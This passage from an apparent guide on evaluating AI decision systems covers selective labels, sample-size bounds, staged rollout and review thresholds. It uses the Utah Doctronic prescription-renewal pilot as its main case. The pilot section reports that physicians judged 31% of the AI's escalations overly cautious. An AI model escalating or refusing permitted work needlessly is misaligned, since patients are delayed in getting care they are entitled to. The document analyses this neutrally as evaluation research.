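The estimate of 70 is rough, since 7 errors in a sample of 66 are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 20%. The p-value is also less reliable than it looks, because Wang's calculation treats the cases as independent. Many come from the same agency or shift, and a quirk in one client's file could produce a dozen similar disagreements. If the 77 disagreements held only as much information as 60 independent ones, the same proportions would give a p-value of about 0.09. There was also only one scheduler, so nobody knows how often a colleague would have judged differently.

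Wang also measured the production model's consistency by rerunning it on 150 of its own recorded cases. It gave the same answer only 72.7% of the time. The same test is useful for human reviewers, and a team can run it by mixing some old cases in with the new ones. If a doctor changes her answer on one in ten scans when she sees them again a month later, nobody should expect a model to match her on 98%.

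The 72.7% is not a fair baseline for the small model's 91%, though Wang takes the result to mean that the small model may be more consistent than the one it learned from. If the recorded decisions and the repeats came from the same process, a model that always gives the same answer to the same case could match the records at most (1 + √(2 × 0.727 − 1)) / 2 = 84% of the time. The small model matched 91%, so something must have differed between the records and the repeats. One likely cause is that Wang had removed recorded rejections that lacked a firm reason, which would make the remaining records easier to predict. This problem doesn't affect the scheduler's verdicts.

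### Outcomes that exist for only some cases

In many fields, outcomes are known only for cases that the human decided one way, a problem called selective labels. This limits outcomes as a standard for comparison, even though they seem more objective than expert judgment. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved.

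| Loan officer | Model in shadow mode | What the lender observes |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Repayment or default |
| Approves | Refuses | Repayment or default, which shows who was right |
| Refuses | Approves | Nothing |
| Refuses | Refuses | Nothing, though here the two decisions have the same effect |

The lender can therefore test the model where it is stricter than the officers but not where it is more generous. Suppose the officers approve 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 of those borrowers default. The model would also approve 700, but 80 of them are people the officers refused. Of the 620 that both approve, 45 default. Nobody knows how many of the other 80 would default, so the model's total could be anywhere from 45 to 125. It would be lower than the officers' 70 only if fewer than 25 of those 80, or about 31%, defaulted. The lender can then judge whether a default rate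 below 31% is plausible for people its officers refused.

D'Amour gives a general formula for the width of the range of possible differences between model and human. If refusing someone who would have repaid costs *c* times as much as lending to someone who defaults, the width is (1 + *c*) times the share of cases that the human refused and the model would approve. In the example, with *c* = 1, that is 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 per application. More data will not narrow the range, which shrinks only if the model less often approves people the human refused, or if we find out whether those people would have repaid.

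Refused applicants might have behaved differently from approved ones with similar files, so an analyst can't safely use the approved applicants' outcomes to fill the gap. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which the data do not record, and never release a young defendant who has one. Every young defendant with an outcome on file then has no tattoo, so a model that recommends releasing all young defendants will look safer than it is. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden information leads to misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds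 that when the judge has information the algorithm lacks, the data can only narrow the answer to a range unless the analyst adds further assumptions.

Standard corrections assume that every kind of case had some chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this assumption rarely reasonable, because people whom every expert would immediately refuse never appear in the labelled data, which leaves no similar cases to estimate their outcomes from.

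### Using lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, describes a way around part of the problem called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 900 while the strict one releases 800. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 900, has the model rank them by risk, and removes the riskiest 100. The outcomes of the remaining 800 are all on record, because the lenient judge released them. The analyst can then compare how many of them failed to return to court with the number among the strict judge's 800.

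Kleinberg and colleagues applied this to New York City, with data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Which judge hears a case there depends mostly on who is working that day, not on a lottery, so the researchers compared judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more, and crime was 9.9% lower. Jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk among those the most lenient judges released would have achieved the same reduction with only 2.8 points more jailing. Jailing the full 6.6 points more in this way would have cut crime by 20.1%.

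"Crime" here means failing to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The paper includes this definition, but someone who reads only the summary could easily miss it.

Contraction requires several decision-makers who differ in leniency and receive similar cases, so it cannot be used in a clinic where two doctors choose their own patients. The lenient judges must also not be unusually good at spotting danger that the data do not record, or the model will get credit for their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model on the lenient judges' releases and using it to predict what happened to defendants whom stricter judges had released. The predictions were about right, which supports using the method in this city.

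The method also cannot test a model that would release people whom even the lenient judges jailed. The study's best-known results come from a simulation of such a model. If the model made every decision, crime could fall by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could fall by 42% with the same amount of crime. These figures depend on borrowed outcomes for the jailed defendants, so they share the weakness described in the tattoo example. Kleinberg and colleagues found qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about hidden information, but the contraction results still deserve more trust. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of judges' overrides, addresses the same problem by extrapolating across judges who release different shares of defendants.

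D'Amour's article comments on a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, based on a randomised trial in which some decision-makers see the AI's advice and others do not. The trial shows exactly how much the advice changes the quality of human decisions, even though many outcomes are missing. It still gives only a range for how well the AI would decide alone, but that range is narrower than one from comparing the AI with only the more lenient group. Some decision-makers must see the advice while making real decisions, so this method belongs to the stage after shadow mode.

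In some fields the deployer can pay to observe the missing outcomes. A lender could approve a random sample of the applicants whom the officers refused and the model would accept, and write off the defaults as the cost of the test. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where such a test would be harmless. The model is used to detect structural heart disease from electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common, but the diagnosis requires an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much. The model's accuracy is therefore known only for patients whose doctors already suspected something, and these patients need the model least. Giving echocardiograms to a random sample of the others would show how accurate the model is for them. A court could not run such a test, because it would have to release defendants it considers dangerous.

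### Outcomes that the decision changed

Even when every case has an outcome, the human's decision may have changed it. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will develop a dangerous infection. Her doctor, who can't see the prediction, suspects the same thing and gives antibiotics, and the infection never appears. The log records a false alarm. Better doctors will prevent more of the infections that the model correctly predicts, so more of its correct warnings will look like mistakes.

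The error can also make the model look more accurate than it is. If doctors expect a patient to die and withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and a model that also predicted death is scored as correct. In the Toronto kidney trial, the model had to predict the surgeons' own decision to operate.

Evaluators can limit the damage by choosing an outcome that the decision has no time to affect, such as a blood culture taken before the first dose. Joshi and colleagues recommend that silent trials measure an outcome close to the prediction and correlated with the one that matters. They also recommend off-policy evaluation, which uses recorded decisions to estimate what would have happened if someone had followed the model instead. The method gives more weight to cases in which the human happened to do what the model advised. But it requires a record of everything that influenced the human, and as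 the tattoo example shows, the record is often incomplete. Joshi and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not hold and want analysts to test how much the result depends on them.

### How many cases are enough

A run without errors puts an upper limit on the error rate but does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* close to 3 / *n*, the upper 95% bound on the error rate. So 250 error-free cases, the number that a pilot in Utah uses as a gate, are still compatible with an error rate of 1.2%. For the home-care system, that would be 12 wrong decisions in an outreach to 1,000 caregivers. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free cases.

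One error raises the bound to about 4.7 / *n* and two errors raise it to 6.3 / *n*. The rule also assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only half, finding no errors gives a bound of 6 / *n*.

The relevant *n* is often much smaller than the number of cases in the log. For the rate of missed infections, *n* is the number of patients who had an infection. The Michigan model's silent run included only 188 such patients, so even if the model had caught every infection, its true miss rate could have been 1.6%.

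A study needs enough disagreements between the model and the human to show that one is the better judge. If the model is right in 60% of them, a team needs about 194 disagreements to have an 80% chance of a significant result. At the home-care study's rate of 77 disagreements in 880 cases, that would take roughly 2,200 cases. With 77 disagreements, a study can reliably detect only splits of about 66 to 34 or wider.

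### Subgroups and serious errors

A model can do well on average but badly for one group of patients or customers. The 3 / *n* rule applies to each group separately, so a clinic with 40 error-free cases from patients over 80 can't exclude an error rate of 7% among them. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, because one group in 20 will look significantly worse by luck. The team should name the groups that matter before the run and collect more cases from the small ones. Selective labels make groups harder to compare. If officers refuse most applicants from one district, that district has the fewest outcomes and the most uncertain results, although a fairer model may help most there.

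Some errors do more harm than others, so a model that makes fewer errors can still be the worse choice. In the home-care study, the small model approved 27.3% of the caregivers whom the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the production model, but it wrongly rejected only 2.4% of the suitable ones, compared with 9.8%. Over the 880 cases, that is about 23 more wrong approvals and 42 fewer wrong rejections. The small model is therefore better only if a wrong approval is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a wrong rejection (42 / 23).

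A wrong rejection usually means that one caregiver out of hundreds does not get a message, while a wrong approval could mean offering a shift to someone who has a conflict with the client. Wang notes that schedulers generally contact fewer people than the models do, even when everyone on the list is suitable, so some of the "wrong" approvals may be harmless. The study does not separate these from the dangerous ones. The published rates imply that in about 71 of the small model's 77 disagreements with the production model, the small model approved someone whom the production model had rejected. This contradicts Wang's description of the disagreements as mostly wrongful rejections, which would be the benign kind.

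A deployer can avoid this uncertainty by having the experts grade each error when they judge it, for example as trivial, costly or dangerous. Different errors may also harm different people. D'Amour points out that a default hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant and never appears in the lender's accounts.

### Deciding in advance what counts as passing

Often the deployer only wants to know that the model isn't much worse than the staff, since it may be cheaper or faster. The right tool is then a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy the deployer would accept. The model passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excludes any loss that large or larger.

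Showing that the model is worse than the human by no more than a set margin is harder than finding no significant difference. Suppose that in 1,000 cases only the model is right in 38 and only the human is right in 42. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.65, and a vendor might announce that the model performs as well as the staff. But the difference is −0.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to +1.4, so the model fails if the margin is 2 points. With the same proportions in 2,000 cases, the interval would be −1.6 to +0.8 and the model would pass. A small study will almost always find no significant difference, so that result is weak evidence that the model performs as well as the staff.

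The deployer should set the margin according to how much harm it can tolerate. On 100,000 decisions a year, a margin of two percentage points allows 2,000 extra errors. A dangerous kind of error may need its own margin.

The team also has to decide before the run begins when it will end. If it tests the results after every batch and stops at the first significant one, it will eventually find a significant difference even if none exists. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Statistical methods for interim checks require stronger evidence at each early look. Stopping early for harm needs a separate rule, so the plan should list the errors that end the run at once.

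A rule that requires a certain number of cases without a mistake can be abused in the same way. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without a mistake. If the team restarts the count after every failure, the model has a 57% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, include the failed ones in the final report and require new cases after every change to the model, as the Toronto team did when it collected a second silent set.

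## Moving from shadow mode to live use in stages

After a successful shadow run, deployers usually give a model authority in steps. At first the model only advises, and then it makes decisions that a person must approve one by one. Later it acts without prior approval and people review its decisions afterward, until finally they audit only a sample.

### What each stage adds

| Stage | Who decides | What it tests for the first time |
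|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Staff, without seeing the model's answer | Accuracy on live cases, and the data feed |
| Advice | Staff, after seeing the answer | How people respond to the model |
| Approval of each decision | A person, who releases or stops what the model prepared | Whether the model's decisions are complete enough to carry out unchanged |
| Review after the fact | The model, and a person checks every case later | Whether people can find and undo errors in time |
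| Sampled audit | The model, and a person checks a share of cases | Whether a sample is enough to notice that performance has worsened |

The advice stage shows whether staff can tell the model's good suggestions from its harmful ones, which was the question that came up in the Kenyan clinics. The model's output must meet a higher standard in the approval stage. "Consider continuing the blood pressure drug" may be adequate advice, but a prescription also needs a dose, a quantity and a pharmacy. At this stage, the deployer can count how often the reviewer releases the draft unchanged.

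The largest step is from approval to review after the fact, because every model error then takes effect, including those a reviewer would have caught beforehand. The review helps only if someone can still reverse the decision. If a patient collects the wrong drug at noon and a doctor finds the mistake at five, a phone call will probably be enough for a cholesterol pill but may come too late for a blood thinner. The deadline for the review should therefore depend on how quickly an error does harm.

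Some systems should never reach the last stage. If a system's errors would be irreversible and reviewers regularly catch them, the deployer has a good reason to stay at the approval stage.

### Rules for promotion, demotion and halting

A rule for moving a system to the next stage needs a number of cases, a minimum score and a separate limit for dangerous errors. A recent example comes from Utah, which can waive some state rules for companies testing AI services. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the terms for Nolla Health, whose app scores acne from five face photographs and chooses a prescription. In the first phase, two physicians review each prescription before it goes out. In the second, physicians review all prescriptions afterwards, and in the last they review at least 10%. To advance, the app's decisions must match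 those of the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases, and it must miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who are not qualified for the drug.

This is a good rule because a high average score cannot compensate for a dangerous mistake. But how strong the evidence is for the second condition depends on how many unqualified patients apply. If only 20 do and the app stops them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. A deployer can enlarge the sample by adding test cases with invented unqualified patients.

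Demoting a system should require less evidence than promoting it, because an unnecessary return to full review takes up some working hours, while a missed problem can hurt people. Suppose auditors check 100 decisions a month and normally disagree with three. A rule that restores full review after eight or more disagreements in a month would cause a false alarm about once every eight years. If the true disagreement rate rose to 10%, the rule would detect the rise in the first month about 79% of the time.

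The plan can list events that should stop the system at once, without a statistical test, such as a logging failure or a renewal for a drug the patient is recorded as allergic to. Someone must also be ready to take over its cases when it stops.

### The terms of Utah's prescription pilot

The best documented example of staged release is an older Utah pilot run by Doctronic, which combines a medical chatbot with a telehealth service. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally participate in prescription renewal decisions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of prescription records, and asks about side effects, other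 drugs and recent illnesses. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. The program covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances, and the system may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title:

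- Phase one covers the first 250 patients. A licensed physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- Phase two covers the next 1,000 patients. Physicians review every decision afterwards.
- In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and clinical outcomes every year.

Press accounts differ from these terms. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that relays a Politico report, says the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class are reviewed. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so that rule would require review of at least 2,250 prescriptions. Under the signed terms, the 250 patients are spread over about 190 drugs, so the system could enter phase two before a physician has reviewed any renewals for some of those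 drugs.

The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure but sets no thresholds it must meet. In phase one, the measures are the share of requests that the AI approves, how often its decisions match those of physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. The approval rate is an odd benchmark for safety, because less careful screening can raise it. The agreement also sets no deadline for the phase two reviews and lists no event that would automatically halt the pilot, although the state can end it at any time and for any reason.

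The pilot started at the approval stage, without a shadow run of renewals. In its application, Doctronic relied on a comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations, and it reports that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. But urgent care is a different task, in which a patient describes a new problem such as a sore throat, while a renewal depends on what has changed since the last visit.

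### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians and that the state has begun an independent review. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases where the AI had recommended it.

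The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, for example because the patient needed new laboratory work. Physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. In terms of 100 requests, the results are roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
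| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought this appropriate | 19 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought this overly cautious | 9 |

Neither article gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there had been 250 requests, 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would be 86% to 94%.

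The 97% is a weaker result than the 91% because, as in discrepant resolution, the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had not agreed. Fierce Healthcare attributes the difference to the disagreement one would expect between reviewers, but that is probably only part of the explanation. If the first physicians' requests had been personal quirks, and the second physicians were equally demanding in general, the second physicians would have supported about 9% of the requests. They supported about a third, which suggests that some of these files did lack something important. The choice of figure would also matter for a gate like Nolla's, since Doctronic would fail a 95% requirement at 91% and pass it at 97%.

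Both figures have a more basic limit. The physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not ask about a symptom, the physician would not see it, and both could make the same mistake. In a policy memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists information that a full health record may contain but a Surescripts record may not, including laboratory trends, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, but patients may decline both. A better test would have physicians interview a random sample of patients themselves before seeing the AI's file.

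### The objections and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to recommend immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, they said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

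The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the two responsible agencies point out that a physician still reviews every renewal. They add that medical professionals examined the plan before launch, that disagreements between the AI and physicians receive a risk score, and that phase two cannot begin until phase one has shown consistent safety. They also invite the board to review the data with them.

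This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but a poor one to the board's main objection, which applies to the later phases. The board's letter does not mention the physician review. Still, safety under full review is not evidence that the review is unnecessary, and the state has not published a standard for "consistent safety".

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, focused on the later phases. In its letter of 25 June, the college argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly refuses refills or serves some groups worse than others. It opposes any move to autonomous renewals until that evidence exists. It also warns of automation bias,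 which could inflate the agreement rate if physicians approve renewals too readily.

In March, a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation. The state's review now partly meets this criticism. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to the staged design itself because human review becomes episodic instead of continuous. But any plan that reduces review does this, so the objection is really to the last stage, and it is stronger for some drugs than for others.

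The pilot has moved more slowly than the company hoped. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in phase one and the state had formed a working group with the board. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that in October the state announced further health pilots with third-party evaluators. The Doctronic agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to a year, so the pilot could reach phase three only if the state extended the agreement or the remaining patients came much faster.

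### What the gate can establish about rare harm

Phase one is large enough to reveal common faults. If the AI missed a dangerous interaction in 2% of cases, 250 patients would almost certainly include at least one such case, though a physician would still have to notice it.

Rare harm may not show up in either phase. Suppose one renewal in 5,000 seriously injures someone. With one renewal per patient, the chance that such a case occurs is about 5% in phase one and 22% across both phases. At 100,000 renewals a year, the same rate would injure 20 people. By the 3 / *n* rule, even a perfect record over all 1,250 patients would be compatible with 240 serious errors a year at that volume.

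The sampled audit in phase three doesn't close this gap. If reviewers check 5% of renewals, they would see on average one of the 20 harmful ones in a year, with a 36% chance of seeing none. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse outcome it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell the company. The state could find more of these cases by matching renewals with hospital records.

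Some harm also takes longer to appear than the gate allows. A patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may seem to need only a routine renewal for several 90-day periods. In phase one, the outcomes also reflect the work of the AI and a physician together. After about three months, the state reported in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the supervised service but gives little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. The risk ratings of the disagreements, which ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", are more informative, although Doctronic supplied the analyses.

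### Updates, new sites and new kinds of case

The results that justify moving a system to the next stage apply only to the version that produced them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases physicians thought it had escalated too cautiously. This could help patients, but it would change the threshold on which the 91% depends. The newly approved cases would come from those the AI had found doubtful, and among these more than two in three escalations were appropriate. The state has said it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution. TechTarget quotes Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. The agreement provides for regular updates to the system's safety parameters but has no rule for repeating a phase afterwards.

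Repeating every stage for each update would discourage useful repairs. The deployer can instead run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one and have people judge the cases on which they differ, plus a sample of the rest. If the versions differ on 2% of 5,000 requests, people would judge 100 disagreements plus the sample. This works well for a changed threshold but less well for a chatbot that asks different questions after the update, because old conversations do not contain answers to the new questions. After such an update, a person should again approve each decision for a fixed number of new patients. The same applies when a supplier replaces the product's underlying language model, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice of any such change.

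A new site usually calls for another shadow run, even if the model is unchanged. The Toronto kidney model failed because of an image format, and a second hospital may have its own formats, codes and delays. The run can be shorter if it mainly checks the data feed. If the patients also differ, the run needs to include enough outcomes to test the threshold again.

A new kind of case should start at the approval stage with its own count, while familiar cases stay at their current stage. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, which it left off the original list for safety reasons. Results for tablets would not show whether the AI asks the right questions about injections.

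Cases can move the other way too. In its May memorandum, the state's AI office proposed removing antiarrhythmics, which control the heartbeat, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed requiring questions about bleeding before every refill, current laboratory values on file, a physician visit at about day 90 and another every six months. These restrictions are sensible, but they weaken the memorandum's case for leaving health records optional, which relies partly on the claim that the list already excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. According to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, which relays an Associated Press report, several drugs are already off the list, including one for arrhythmia. The office based its proposals on concerns from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards and on advice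 from clinical experts. If a harm is too rare to show up in 250 patients, such advice may be the only warning before someone is hurt.

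## Choosing which cases a person reviews

When people no longer check every answer, the deployer has to choose which ones they review. A good choice depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, how serious an error would be, and whether the reviewer would correct it.

### The review threshold

A review is worthwhile when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is wrong, *r* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, *L* the loss that the correction avoids and *C* the cost of the review. The rule is then:

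review if *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a company uses a model to approve or refuse its employees' expense claims. A review costs $2 of someone's time, reviewers correct 80% of the wrong answers they see, and a wrong answer costs $100. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is wrong, the company should review a claim when *p* × 0.8 × $100 is more than $2, which is when *p* is above 2.5%. Reviewing 1,000 claims with a 10% error probability would cost $2,000 and save $8,000, while reviewing the same number with a 1% error probability would still cost $2,000 but save only $800.

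This assumes that reviewers never override a correct answer. If they override 1% of correct answers, and each of these mistakes costs $100, reviewing a correct answer costs another $1 on average. The condition becomes 80*p* − (1 − *p*) > 2, and the threshold rises to 3 / 81, or about 3.7%.

The threshold is sensitive to wrongful overrides. It would rise to 8.2% if reviewers wrongly overrode 5% of correct answers instead of 1%, but only to 7.3% if they corrected 40% of errors instead of 80%.

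Wrongful overrides also limit how much review can help when errors are expensive. If every error cost $10,000, the simple rule would have the company review any claim with an error probability above 0.025%. But if a wrongful override also costs $10,000, the threshold is about 1.3%. It stays above 1.2% however much both costs rise, because below that level reviewers would introduce more errors than they removed. For expensive decisions, it therefore makes sense to have a second person confirm each override before it takes effect.

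The company should apply the rule to each claim separately, since a mistake on a $5,000 claim costs more than one on a $20 claim. If there are too few reviewers, they should start with the claims where a review saves the most. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so a value of *r* measured on test cases full of mistakes will probably be too high.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

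The threshold is related to a rule that C. K. Chow published in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input when the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of refusing divided by the cost of an error. With the company's figures, that ratio is 2 / 100, or 2%. Chow's rule is the same as the review rule when the reviewer corrects every error and never spoils a correct answer.

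Reviewers are better at some cases than others, so the cases that are hardest for the model aren't always the best ones to hand over. Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims that depend on a photo of the damage and 100 that depend on the wording of the policy. The model gets 10 of the photo claims and 15 of the wording claims wrong, while a claims handler working alone would get 3 and 20 wrong. If the handler has time to decide only 100 claims, assigning them the photo claims leaves 18 errors in total, while assigning them the wording claims leaves 30.

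| Who decides | Errors in 200 claims |
|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 25 |
| The handler takes the wording claims, where the model is least reliable | 30 |
| The handler takes the photo claims | 18 |

Choosing cases by the model's doubt alone makes the result worse than having no handler at all.

Learning-to-defer methods avoid this mistake by also modelling which cases the human handles well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), where they train the model and its deferral rule together, taking the human's decisions into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give. During training, the system gets credit for deferring whenever the expert was right about that case. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this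 leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

These methods need cases for which the team knows the model's answer, the human's answer and the correct answer. A shadow run can supply all three. After launch, people decide only the deferred cases, so the team stops learning how well people would do on the rest. The deferral rule also goes out of date when experienced staff leave.

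Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) point out another difference between deferral and review in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*. In deferral, the model decides some cases alone and leaves the rest to a person, whereas a person who receives advice from a model can accept or ignore it. Advice that contradicts the person's own view takes time to resolve. Their algorithm therefore gives advice only when the person will probably accept it, and its training weighs the expected gain against that time. They tested it with simulated people, so it remains unclear how well it would work with real ones.

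People's reactions to advice can easily cancel its benefit. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone and people with the algorithm's help. The combination did best in only 16. In the paper's own experiment, participants each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. Those who did best had help from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure, and they beat both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. A team using the review rule should therefore measure *r* with the model's answer on the reviewer's screen, because a reviewer who would get a case right alone may still approve the model's wrong answer.

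### Calibration

The rule requires an accurate probability of error, but many models report scores that only look like probabilities. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 97% of the answers it gives with 97% confidence are correct. To check this, a team can group past answers by stated confidence and count the errors in each group.

Suppose the expense model assigns an error probability of 2% to each of 1,000 claims, but 60 of its answers are wrong. The company reviews none of them because 2% is below its threshold of 3.7%. At the true error rate of 6%, each review would have saved an average of $1.86 after costs (81 × 0.06 − 3), so the company loses about $1,860 by not reviewing the claims.

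If the scores at least rank the claims correctly, the team can easily fix this by replacing each score with the error rate it has observed among recent cases with similar scores. It has to recalculate these rates when the model or the mix of cases changes.

Calibrated scores aren't always useful for choosing cases. A model that is wrong on 5% of claims and gives each one a 5% error probability is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to review one claim before another. Good overall calibration can also hide a group with a high error rate. If the model is wrong on 1% of domestic claims and 11% of foreign ones, and a fifth of the claims are foreign, an error probability of 3% for every claim is correct on average. Nobody would then review the foreign claims, although their error rate is well above the threshold.

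### Errors that confidence does not reveal

Even a calibrated model makes some errors with high confidence. If it gives 50,000 answers at 99% confidence, about 500 will be wrong, and a rule that sends cases to a person only when the chance of error is above 3.7% will miss all of them. The model had no information that distinguished these errors from the correct answers, or its confidence would have been lower. To find them, the reviewer needs another source of information, such as a second database or a customer's complaint.

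Unfamiliar inputs are more dangerous because the model's stated probabilities may be meaningless for them. A model that sorts receipts into meals, travel and equipment must put even a lease into one of those categories, and it may assign that category a high probability. The Toronto kidney model flagged every scan after the image format changed. A deployer should therefore check inputs separately for unknown formats, missing fields, new languages and other differences from the training data, and send unusual inputs to a person regardless of the model's score.

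A team can ask a language model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, but the model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its answer, and the number may not match how often answers with that rating are right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before its training as an assistant and clearly less so afterwards. GPT-4 is an old model, and the probabilities it computes are not the same as the confidence it states in words, but the result is a good reason to test calibration again with each new version.

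Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and treat differing answers as a sign of uncertainty. The production model in the home-care study repeated its recorded decision only 73% of the time, so this method would have exposed many uncertain answers. It cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time, such as misinterpreting a company policy.

### Auditing the unflagged cases

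A company that reviews only flagged claims will learn almost nothing about its errors on the others. This is another form of the selective labels problem. The company can address it by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims. The two teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do this when they route cases by a language model's confidence.

By the threshold rule, each of these extra reviews loses money. Suppose the company leaves 90,000 claims a month unreviewed and believes that 1% of the answers are wrong. At that error rate, checking 300 of the claims at random loses an average of $2.19 per claim, or about $660 a month. But if the true error rate is 6%, not reviewing the 90,000 claims loses the company roughly $167,000 a month, and the random sample is the cheapest way to discover this.

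The reviewers' own mistakes complicate the result. At a true error rate of 1%, they would override about 5 of the 300 answers. Two or three of these overrides would correct errors, and three would replace correct answers with wrong ones. At 6%, they would override about 17, so the two rates would still be easy to tell apart. But a second person should check the overrides before they are used to estimate the error rate, and the estimate has to allow for errors the reviewers missed.

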